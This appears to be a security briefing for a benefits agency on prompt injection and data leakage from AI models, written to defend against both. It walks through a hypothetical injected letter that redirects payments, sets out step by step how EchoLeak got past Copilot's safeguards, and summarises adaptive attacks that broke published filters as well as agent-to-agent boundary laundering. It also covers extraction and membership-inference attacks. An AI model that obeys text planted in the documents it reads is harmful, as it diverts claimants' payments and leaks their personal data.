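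1. The landlord adds text in tiny, pale type that a person would overlook. It looks like an agency procedure and tells the reader to replace the claimant's bank details with the landlord's.
2. The claimant uploads the letter without noticing. The agency stores the letter's hash and records who supplied it, and both records are accurate.
3. A caseworker asks the assistant to summarise the claim. The assistant fetches the letter, and the model receives the agency's instructions, the caseworker's request and the letter as one sequence of tokens.
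4. The model follows the landlord's text and calls the tool that updates records.
5. The policy engine approves the call, because every credential is genuine and the rules let the assistant update records.
6. The next payment goes to the landlord. The log shows a routine update by the assistant on the caseworker's behalf.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never uses an AI assistant puts instructions in material it reads. Security engineers call an assistant that follows those instructions a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who has none. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Attestation is All You Need* that existing defences check "identity, but not intent".

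Databases solved a similar problem by accepting commands and data through separate channels, but a language model receives both through the same channel. Developers can label who wrote each piece of text and train the model to follow those labels, but nothing guarantees that it will. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that prompt injection may therefore be impossible to eliminate, according to *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, sent to NIST.

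### EchoLeak

The best-documented real case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal an organisation's data by sending an employee one email. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their messages and files, so it could retrieve the attacker's email along with confidential documents. Hidden instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential details into a web address in its answer. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past each of Copilot's safeguards.

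| Obstacle | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for prompt injections | The email read like an ordinary business request to its recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | The attacker used a way of writing links that the filter did not recognise |
| The need for the employee to click | The address belonged to an image, which the chat window loaded automatically |
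| A rule that allowed images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service fetched the image from the attacker's site |

The request for the image carried the stolen details to the attacker, so the attack worked even though Copilot had no tool for sending email. The employee only had to ask a question that caused Copilot to retrieve the message.

The security company Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately. The method worked on a widely used product, but Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

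Similar flaws appeared before and after. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in Copilot that attackers could exploit only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. ShadowLeak, reported in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The tool sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace on its own machines.

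The benefits agency can close this route by stopping the assistant's chat window from loading any outside content. Allowing only approved sites is weaker, because one of those sites may fetch pages from anywhere, as a site on Microsoft's list did.

### Filters and training against attackers who adapt

Many defences try to remove hostile instructions before the model reads them, or to make the model refuse them. Developers often test these defences on a fixed set of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly generated several hostile texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to write the next batch. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

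The attacks broke all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences. The table gives results for defences against prompt injection.

| How the defence works | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks text by source, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
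| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a second model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Uses a second model to detect attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| Reruns the task without the user's request, and looks for repeated actions | MELON | 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a common test of agents that handle email, banking and travel, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Many successful texts did not look hostile. One kind presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to finish before it could do the user's task, so repeating the user's request didn't help. In a subset of the tests, the human competitors as a group succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

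Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, for some filters, the filter's confidence score after every attempt. A landlord who sends one letter gets no such help, although anyone can practise on the open-weight model the agency started from. Filters are still worth having because they stop crude attacks cheaply, but they do not justify giving the assistant more power.

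Models have improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a competition in which 464 people attempted 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 139 attempts at the lowest rate, or eight at the highest, for a better-than-even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a skilled attacker learns from failures and can reuse text that works.

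Other recent results vary. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that attacking models trained with two published methods never succeeded against frontier models, so they had no successes to learn from. It also notes that OpenAI has reported success with GPT-Red, an internal model trained to attack other models. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark, TRAP, on which attacks succeeded 13% to 43% of the time across six frontier models. Success rates depend on the attacker and the task as well as the model, so the agency cannot treat a vendor's figure as a measure of its own risk.

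A defence may also get a perfect score because the test's attacks are weak. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used a second model to remove suspicious instructions from everything an agent's tools returned. With this simple filter in place, no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against GPT-4o. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and proposed stronger ones that adapt to the defence.

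### How CaMeL limits a misled model

Architectural defences assume that hostile text will sometimes mislead the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from 2025, applies this principle by dividing the work between two models. It builds on a proposal that Willison made in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

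1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted documents. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It fetches documents and stores them where the planning model cannot read them.
3. When the program needs a fact from a document, a second model reads the document and returns the fact. This model has no tools.
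4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed policies and allows or refuses the call.

If the caseworker asks only for a summary, the program doesn't call the tool that updates records, so hidden text in the landlord's letter can at worst make the second model return a bad summary. If the caseworker asks the assistant to update the rent from the letter, the program includes that call, but a policy can allow it to take the rent figure from the letter and never the bank details.

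*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee that the user's request and other trusted information determine the plan, and that the agent can take only actions in the plan. Untrusted data can influence which planned branch the agent follows but cannot add a new one. The guarantee does not ensure that the data are true, so the landlord can still overstate the rent.

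This defense also depends on careful policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file requested, and an attack succeeded because the policy checks were off. In another group of tests with the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded with one model. Turning the checks on blocked every attack but greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. CaMeL's interpreter can also miss some indirect influences, so a value can keep a trusted label even though an untrusted document helped determine it.

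CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time while the program is running, so they cannot easily express rules such as "after any change of bank details, the claimant must receive a notice". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, converts the whole program into a map of possible steps and checks the map against such rules before anything runs. If the program could break a rule, the planning model gets an example of the failure and tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the check can reject some safe programs.

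### What CaMeL costs in failed tasks and computing

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in published tests, but its agents finish fewer ordinary tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared CaMeL's published result for GPT-4o with their own run of the undefended model. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, adapted CaMeL's released code to run the full AgentDojo test. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, in multi-agent systems.

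| Test | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | None | 53.6%, compared with 83.0% undefended |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97, or 30% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.2%, compared with 12.9% undefended | 21.6 percentage points fewer on average, and 13.4 fewer for the two strongest models, in a separate test of industrial tasks |

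The failures occur mainly because the planning model has to commit to a program before anyone has read the documents. If a letter reveals that the agent needs another step, CaMeL cannot add it, though an ordinary agent could. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that one model often retrieved the right information under CaMeL but stopped before doing what the user had asked.

CaMeL also uses more computing, especially for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), input rose from about 1.8 million tokens to 2.95 million, and output from about 13,000 to 456,000. The defended agents had five attempts at each task, which may account for part of the increase. The planning model produced most of the output, because its plans had to cover many possible screens. The benefits assistant calls a few fixed tools, so its plans should be much shorter.

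If CaMeL lowered the assistant's success rate by 13.4 percentage points, as it did for the strongest models, 13,400 more requests would fail out of 100,000 a day. Finishing them by hand, at five minutes each, would occupy about 140 people full time. If only 5% of requests can change a record, the agency could use CaMeL for those alone and let an assistant that cannot change anything handle the rest. About 670 more requests would then fail each day, which is work for seven people. That much extra work seems reasonable for protecting payments, provided the agency first measures the failure rate on its own tasks.

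### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

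They call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source has this weakness. They address it by giving each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of their test attacks succeeded, and average task success fell by only another 3.2 percentage points. If the benefits agency uses one agent to read letters and another to update records, the connection between them needs the same separation of instructions and data.

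### Permissions for the benefits assistant

The agency can apply the same idea through permissions, even without CaMeL. FDD argues that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which the agent had permission to do something it should never have been able to do. It recommends starting with the unacceptable outcomes and designing the system so that they cannot happen. For the benefits agency, one such outcome is a payment to a new account that the claimant did not choose.

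Each agent needs its own identity so the policy engine can distinguish the one that reads letters from the one that updates records. The reading agent should have no tools that change anything. The updating agent should receive fixed fields, such as a rent figure, rather than free text. The ten-minute token described earlier should also limit each agent to the claim the caseworker has open.

| Action | What the assistant may do | Who approves |
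|---|---|---|
| Read a claim | Open the one record named in the caseworker's token | Nobody, within that limit |
| Write to a claimant | Save a draft, with the address taken from the record | The caseworker sends it |
| Correct a rent figure | Propose a value and show the document it came from | The caseworker |
| Change bank or contact details | Nothing; the caseworker uses a separate form | The caseworker and the claimant |
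| Delete a record | Nothing | A manager, outside the assistant |
| Contact an outside website | Nothing | Nobody can approve it through the assistant |

The letter's address comes from the record so that a hostile document can't supply a new one. Under these permissions, the landlord's attack fails at the fourth step. The assistant may still try to change the bank details, but it has no tool to do so.

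The agency should test the permissions without relying on the model to act safely. *Bounded Agents* does this by assuming that the attacker already controls the model's tool calls. Testers at the benefits agency could replace the model with a script that requests every forbidden action, and confirm that the policy engine refuses each one. They should also check that caseworkers can still finish their ordinary tasks.

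### The joint guidance of May 2026

Official advice now covers many of these controls. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the NSA and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), sorts the risks of agents into five categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example at the benefits agency |
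|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | The assistant can open all 2 million records |
| Design and configuration | Permissions are too broad from the start, or the system checks them only once | An approval from the morning still works after the caseworker has closed the claim |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unexpected way, or an attacker misleads it | It closes difficult claims to shorten the queue |
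| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | A false summary leads another agent to stop a payment |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which component caused an action | Three agents handled a claim, and their logs do not match |

The guidance recommends a distinct cryptographic identity for every agent, short-lived credentials for powerful actions, and a central policy check on each request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

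It also advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, that rules out the benefits assistant, since even a summary draws on personal records. The agency could follow the advice strictly by using agents only for work such as searching published policy. If it goes further, an assistant that reads one claim at a time and drafts text for a caseworker is the easiest to justify. Letting the assistant change payments is much harder to justify, because the time it saves is small compared with the harm of a wrong change. The agency should record who accepted the remaining risk.

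### Checking what an agent does while it runs

Permissions determine whether each individual action is acceptable. Li and colleagues propose also checking whether an agent's behaviour as a whole fits its task. They designed their system, AEGIS, for the large shared computers that scientists use, where an agent typically inherits all of a researcher's access. AEGIS provides signed evidence of what the agent has done, whereas conventional attestation covers only which software is running.

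Before an agent starts, AEGIS assigns it a profile of the files, tools, network addresses and data volumes that its task should need. A monitor in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. Every second, the monitor signs a report and sends it to a central verifier, which checks the report against the profile. The system can slow the agent down, remove its access to files, pause it or shut it down, depending on how serious a violation is.

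The researchers tried four kinds of attack, three times each. AEGIS detected all of them, typically about half a second after they began, and raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions. It also compares agents with each other, so it detected when one left data in a shared folder for another to send out. In a separate simulation without an optional list of known attack patterns, it detected three of the four kinds.

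These are small tests of attacks that the researchers built themselves, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the quality of its profiles. It also reacts only after a violation, and 50 to 519 bytes had typically left before it detected an attack. That is a small part of a scientific dataset but enough to contain a name and a bank account number. At the benefits agency, a monitor at this level would detect a connection to an unfamiliar address. It would probably not detect the landlord's change, because an update to the wrong field of a record uses the same program and connection as a legitimate one.

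### What approval achieves at 200 decisions a day

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions limits the harm from hostile inputs only if the person examines each action. Suppose a caseworker makes 20 requests a day and each leads to ten actions that need approval, or 200 a day. Reviewing them takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds each but only about 17 minutes at five seconds each, so a busy caseworker has a strong incentive to rush.

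Attacks would also be very rare among so many requests. The agency's 5,000 caseworkers would approve a million requests a day. If ten of those were for hostile changes, the average caseworker would meet one every 500 working days, after approving about 100,000 harmless ones. The agency would be unwise to expect caseworkers to notice. The log would still name the caseworker who approved each action, and that person could be blamed for a fault in the design.

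Each approval would be more useful if the agency required fewer of them. If claimants change their bank account once every four years on average, the agency handles about 2,000 changes per working day. Checking each one for three minutes would take 100 hours a day, or the time of about 13 people. Ten hostile changes in a day would be one in 200 requests, which gives staff a reason to stay alert. The agency could let reversible actions go ahead without approval if it keeps the old values and can restore them.

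Approvers also need information that the model did not write, because a misled model can give a persuasive reason for a bad change. The approval screen should show the old value, the new value and the document the new value came from, all taken directly from the agency's systems. The agency can test whether approval works by planting 100 false changes a month and counting how many of them staff reject. If staff reject only 60, the agency should assume that a large share of real attacks would also get through.

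Changes to bank details need a safeguard that does not depend on a caseworker's attention. The agency can send a message to the claimant's existing phone number and hold the first payment to a new account until the claimant confirms. The landlord's attack would fail even if a caseworker had approved the change without reading it. The same rule has to cover changes to phone numbers, or an attacker could change the number first and confirm the new account themselves.

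## Preventing personal and secret data from leaking through the model

Even an AI assistant that cannot change records can disclose them. Data can leak from the benefits agency through its AI systems in four ways, none of which requires a break-in.

| Route | What gets out | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Documents that the search tool fetches without checking the user's rights | Any caseworker whose question happens to match them |
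| Memorisation | Details from the case files used for fine-tuning | Anyone who can query the model |
| Prompts and logs | Copies of requests, fetched documents and answers | Engineers, a vendor, or an intruder in the log store |
| Public chatbots | Whatever staff paste or upload | The chatbot's provider, and anyone who gets into the account |

### Checking rights on every document

Before the assistant can search the agency's documents, a program with access to all of them has to build an index of their passages. Searching this index bypasses the access rights on the original files unless the agency applies those rights to the index too. Without this, a caseworker who asks about sick-pay rules might get an answer based on a letter in a colleague's disciplinary file.

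Telling the model to keep such a letter to itself is not enough. A model usually follows an instruction of this kind, but a persistent user may talk it round, and a filter that scans answers for restricted text will miss a paraphrase. The check has to come before the model receives the document:

1. The index stores each document's access rights with every passage taken from it.
2. The search covers only passages that this caseworker may read. If the tool picked the five closest matches first and then dropped four forbidden ones, the answer would rest on a single document.
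3. The policy engine checks each result against the current rights, because the index's copy may be hours out of date.
4. The assistant adds the remaining passages to the prompt.
5. If none remain, the assistant replies as it would if no such document existed. A refusal that mentioned a restricted file would confirm that the colleague has one.

At five documents per request, the third step doubles the policy engine's daily load, but the load stays well within the engine's capacity. Saved answers need the same check, because the assistant skips all five steps if it writes a summary for a manager and reuses the saved copy for a caseworker.

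These checks enforce whatever access rights exist, including those granted carelessly. A folder that someone left open to all 5,000 caseworkers may have caused no trouble for years because nobody knew where to look, but an assistant that searches by meaning will find it when answering an ordinary question. The agency should therefore start with an empty index and add each folder only after its owner has confirmed who may read it.

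Without these limits, a user could also learn whether a document is in the store. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone who already has a document asks about one part of it and compares the answer with the rest of the document. A close match suggests that the system retrieved the document. At the benefits agency, this attack could confirm that a particular person has made a claim. Restricting the search to the claim a caseworker has open removes most of this risk.

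### What permitted documents reveal together

Suppose a claimant has fled a violent partner and the agency has restricted access to the new address. A caseworker is still allowed to read three other documents in the file: a refund for a train ticket, a letter from a child's new school, and a payment to a housing charity. None of them contains the address, but a model's summary of all three could name the town and suggest that the family is living in the charity's refuge.

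Each document passed its access check, so the checks worked as designed. An experienced caseworker could have drawn the same conclusion, but would have needed time and a reason to look. The assistant may draw it unasked while summarising the claim. US classification rules address the same problem with secret material by allowing officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the separate items do not.

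A summary of unrestricted documents can reveal something sensitive that none of them reveals alone. Labels that travel with the data don't prevent this, because the summary inherits only unrestricted labels. The agency has to decide in advance which conclusions to protect and withhold the documents that lead to them. For claimants in hiding, the simplest rule is to withhold the whole file from the assistant. For everyone else, limiting each request to one claim prevents the assistant from combining facts about different people.

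Statistics leak in a similar way. Suppose the agency's assistant for managers answers questions only about groups of at least ten claimants. A manager asks how many people at one office receive a disability supplement, and the answer is 12. The manager then asks for the same figure without claimants born on a certain date, and gets 11. Both groups meet the minimum, but if only one claimant at that office was born on that date, the manager knows this person receives the supplement. Adding a little random noise to each count hides the difference. Differential privacy is a method for determining how much noise is enough, and developers can also apply it to training.

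### Recovering personal details from a fine-tuned model

The agency can set access rights for each document in the store, but not for what a model has learned from each file. Fine-tuning on 50,000 case files changes one set of weights, and every caseworker who uses the model queries all of those weights.

Language models can memorise parts of their training text, and getting a model to reproduce that text is called extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, almost word for word and without bypassing any safeguards. They tested four commercial models on eleven copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. Makhlouf and colleagues found that extraction increases with repetition in the training data and with model size.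 A famous book probably appears there many times, while a claimant's letter may appear only once, so the Harry Potter figures are a poor guide to the risk of a model leaking the letter.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran a test closer to the benefits agency's situation in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They took real medical and legal questions from online forums, added invented names, email addresses and other personal details, and fine-tuned models on these texts. They then tried to recover the details of named individuals by ranking possible answers by the probability the model assigned to them. The table shows how often the right answer was in the top 50 for a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the medical data, when the attacker knew only the person's name.

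| Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |

The first column measures how often details can be guessed, since many email addresses contain the owner's name. The difference between the columns is the leakage due to fine-tuning. It was larger when the attacker knew more. For an attacker who had a copy of the person's record with the personal details removed, the difference was about 12 percentage points for email addresses and 15 for cities.

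Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a short summary of the person's symptoms and could make five guesses, fine-tuning did not help recover email addresses from a 3-billion-parameter model, but it raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points for the 7-billion model and by 13.8 for the 14-billion model.

If the eight-percentage-point gain for email addresses applied to 50,000 fine-tuning files, an attacker's 50 best guesses would include the correct address for about 4,000 more claimants. The real figure could be lower, because Furukawa and Oprea deliberately repeated people's details across conversations. Their attack also needs the probabilities behind each answer. The assistant's users can't see these, but a thief who copied the weights could compute them.

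Removing personal details before training is one defence, but the software for it makes many mistakes. Furukawa and Oprea used Presidio, a common Microsoft tool, which left nearly half of the mentions of places in the text and sometimes mistook quantities of medicine for dates of birth. Training on scrubbed text also led their medical model to write placeholders in 36% of its responses to tasks that required personal details, such as editing a letter to a doctor. Because scrubbing misses some personal details, the agency should treat scrubbed case files as personal data.

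### Finding out whose files trained a model

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. Finding out can itself be harmful. If the agency trained a model only on proven fraud cases, confirming that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that they had committed fraud.

A membership inference attack works because a model tends to give a higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not trained on. Stronger versions compare the model with reference models the attacker trained on similar data. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used 128 reference models to show that such attacks can succeed on pre-trained language models, although training that many is expensive.

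Attackers can more easily identify a fine-tuned model's training records if the model has trained too long on a small dataset. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), an attack on a model that had almost completely memorised its training data ranked a random training record above a random outside record 87.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports more modest results. In one set of tests, its best attack recognised 30% of the training records while wrongly flagging 10% of the others.

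At those rates, the attack would work poorly for searching the whole population of claimants. If the agency trained on 50,000 of its 2 million files, the attack would correctly flag 15,000 claimants and wrongly flag 195,000, so only about 7% of those flagged would have files in the training set. The attack is more useful against one person. An attacker who already thought it 50% likely that a neighbour's file was in the training set would be 75% sure after a positive result.

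*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found the same weakness in LiRA, a leading attack. It became much less precise when few of the records tested were from the training data and the model had not overfitted. Standard measures against overfitting, such as early stopping, gave good protection in those tests without reducing accuracy. The agency should use them on any model it fine-tunes, although they are not guaranteed to stop a better attack.

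### Differential privacy and what ε = 1 means for one claimant

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. It limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a calculation, which may be a published count or a trained model. In the standard definition, which *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example,

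Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, D might include a claimant's file that D′ leaves out. The smaller ε is, the less difference the file can make. The term δ allows a tiny probability that the limit fails, and it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of claimants.

With ε = 1, and setting δ aside, no result can be more than e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely with the claimant's file as without it. This includes a model that writes out the claimant's address. The formula also limits what an attacker can conclude about whether the file was in the training set:

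| ε | Largest change in likelihood | An attacker who was 50% sure can become at most | An attacker who was 2.5% sure can become at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% sure | 6.5% sure |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% sure | 16% sure |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% sure | 98.7% sure |

These worst-case limits hold against any attack, including future ones. Actual attacks may achieve much less. In *LLM-CEG*, a model with ε = 8 resisted the tested attack as well as one with ε = 0.5. But at ε = 8, the protection comes almost entirely from the weakness of known attacks rather than from the guarantee.

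Developers usually train such a model with a method called DP-SGD. For each training example, the software calculates how the example would change the weights, and shrinks that change if it exceeds a fixed limit. It then sums the changes from a large batch and adds enough random noise to obscure any one example's contribution. An accounting program calculates the total ε over all the training steps.

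The guarantee depends on what counts as one example. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a claimant's file filled ten sequences, the limit for the whole file would be about 20. That allows a change in probability by a factor of nearly 500 million, so the guarantee would be too weak to be useful. The agency would have to count everything from one claimant as a single example. Even then, the guarantee would not cover facts about the claimant in other people's files, such as a partner's claim.

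### The cost in accuracy

The noise that hides individual examples also makes a model less accurate. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which had both models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the articles' claims.

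| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% |
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation of a text (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% |

Google's team describes VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy protection may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, which also benefits from newer training methods. But the team detected no memorisation when it tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some.

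Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model costs less, but it may teach the model very little. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that did not exist when it was first trained. When the model wrote about those products, 32.9% of its claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with ε = 8. In a smaller experiment with invented facts, a model learned none of them at an ε of 13 or below, even after seeing each one 900 times.

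A model that has failed to learn a fact may still answer with a false one. The benefits agency's model, for example, could confidently state the wrong savings limit. Private training therefore makes it more important to retrieve the rules rather than rely on the model's weights.

The agency should therefore stop fine-tuning on real case files and retrieve them instead. Retrieval lets it check each caseworker's access rights, correct a mistake the same day, and delete a file without retraining a model. If the assistant needs to learn the agency's style, staff can write a few thousand invented cases and fine-tune on those and published policy. The agency should return to fine-tuning on real files only if a model trained on them does clearly better in tests. It would then need to remove duplicates, stop training early, and apply differential privacy to each claimant's records as a whole. With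 an ε of 1, the model may learn too little to justify the effort.

### How long to keep prompts

Each request to the assistant can create a second copy of the claimant's data. If the system logs full prompts, 100,000 requests a day with five fetched documents each will add 500,000 document copies to the log store daily, or 125 million in a year of 250 working days. Engineers who aren't authorized to open the claims database may be able to read all of these copies. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

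The agency can avoid most of these copies by logging each document's identifier and hash instead of its text. An investigator with the right permissions can then fetch the original. Prompts and answers exist only in the log, so the agency has to choose how long to keep them.

| What the log contains | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of prompts and answers | 30 days | Enough to look into most complaints and faults |
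| Who asked, which claim, which documents and which tools | At least a year | Shows who saw what, with little personal detail |
| Text connected with an open complaint or investigation | Until it closes | Needed as evidence |
| Answers used in a decision | As long as the claim file | Belongs in the claim file, under its access rights |

These retention periods are judgements, and records laws may require longer ones. Keeping text for 30 days instead of a year cuts the number of prompts that one break-in could expose from 25 million to about 2.2 million. But staff may not discover an intrusion until several months later, after the text has been deleted. The second row is a compromise, because investigators can still list the claims that a stolen account opened.

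When the agency deletes data, it also has to delete any copies in backups, in error reports and with vendors. It should also not use old prompts as training data, since that would move their contents from a deletable log into model weights, which are hard to correct.

### Official material in public chatbots

The controls described so far apply only to the agency's own systems. Staff can get around all of them by copying official material into a public chatbot. Two public-sector cases from 2025 show how this happens.

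The first involved people who had asked the New South Wales government for help after the 2022 floods. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The first public estimate, in October, was that up to 3,000 people were affected, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. Forensic analysts later put the number at 2,031, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The spreadsheet included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information, but no bank details or passport numbers. The authority found no evidence that anyone else had obtained the data.

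*New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reports that an official told a parliamentary hearing that internal IT monitoring had detected the file. The contractor had downloaded it from the programme's case system and uploaded it to a personal account. Working out what it contained took months because the authority could not inspect the account and the contractor at first handed over the wrong files.

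In the second case, unnamed officials told Politico that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT* repeats their account. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automated alerts. No report says how many people were affected or that the documents contained personal data.

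CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the agency's block, with security controls in place, as Coyer also reports in *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives*. CISA's published statements neither confirm nor deny the uploads. In February 2026, Senator Charles Grassley asked the agency to list the documents and say whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing them. The outcome of the internal review is not public.

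Uploading a government document to public ChatGPT puts a copy in an account that the government does not control. This harm is more certain than the one The Independent warned about, which is that the material could reach ChatGPT's nearly one billion users. Such a leak is possible but unlikely for a single document, because a later model would have to be trained on it, memorise it and reproduce it for someone.

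Automated monitoring found both uploads, but only after the data had left. It would probably have missed a caseworker who photographed a screen or typed details into a phone, so these cases don't show how common the practice is. The benefits agency should block uploads to public chatbots from its laptops. It should allow few exceptions, only for named tasks and never for official documents.

It should also limit exports from the claims database. A caseworker has about 400 cases, so an export of 12,000 rows would cover 30 caseworkers' cases and should need a manager's approval. The Reconstruction Authority has since restricted manual downloads and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools. An approved assistant that works well should also help, because staff would have less reason to use other AI tools.

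### Data the assistant should never receive

Access checks, log limits and filters all fail sometimes, so the agency should keep the most damaging data away from the model altogether.

| Data | Use in training | Use in retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy and blank letters | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary case files | No | Yes, one claim at a time |
| Bank account numbers | No | No; the letter tool inserts them after the model has finished |
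| Files of claimants in hiding | No | No; a small trained team handles these claims by hand |
| Informants' names and open fraud inquiries | No | No |
| Passwords and access keys | No | No |
| Classified material | No | No; it needs a separate system approved for that level |

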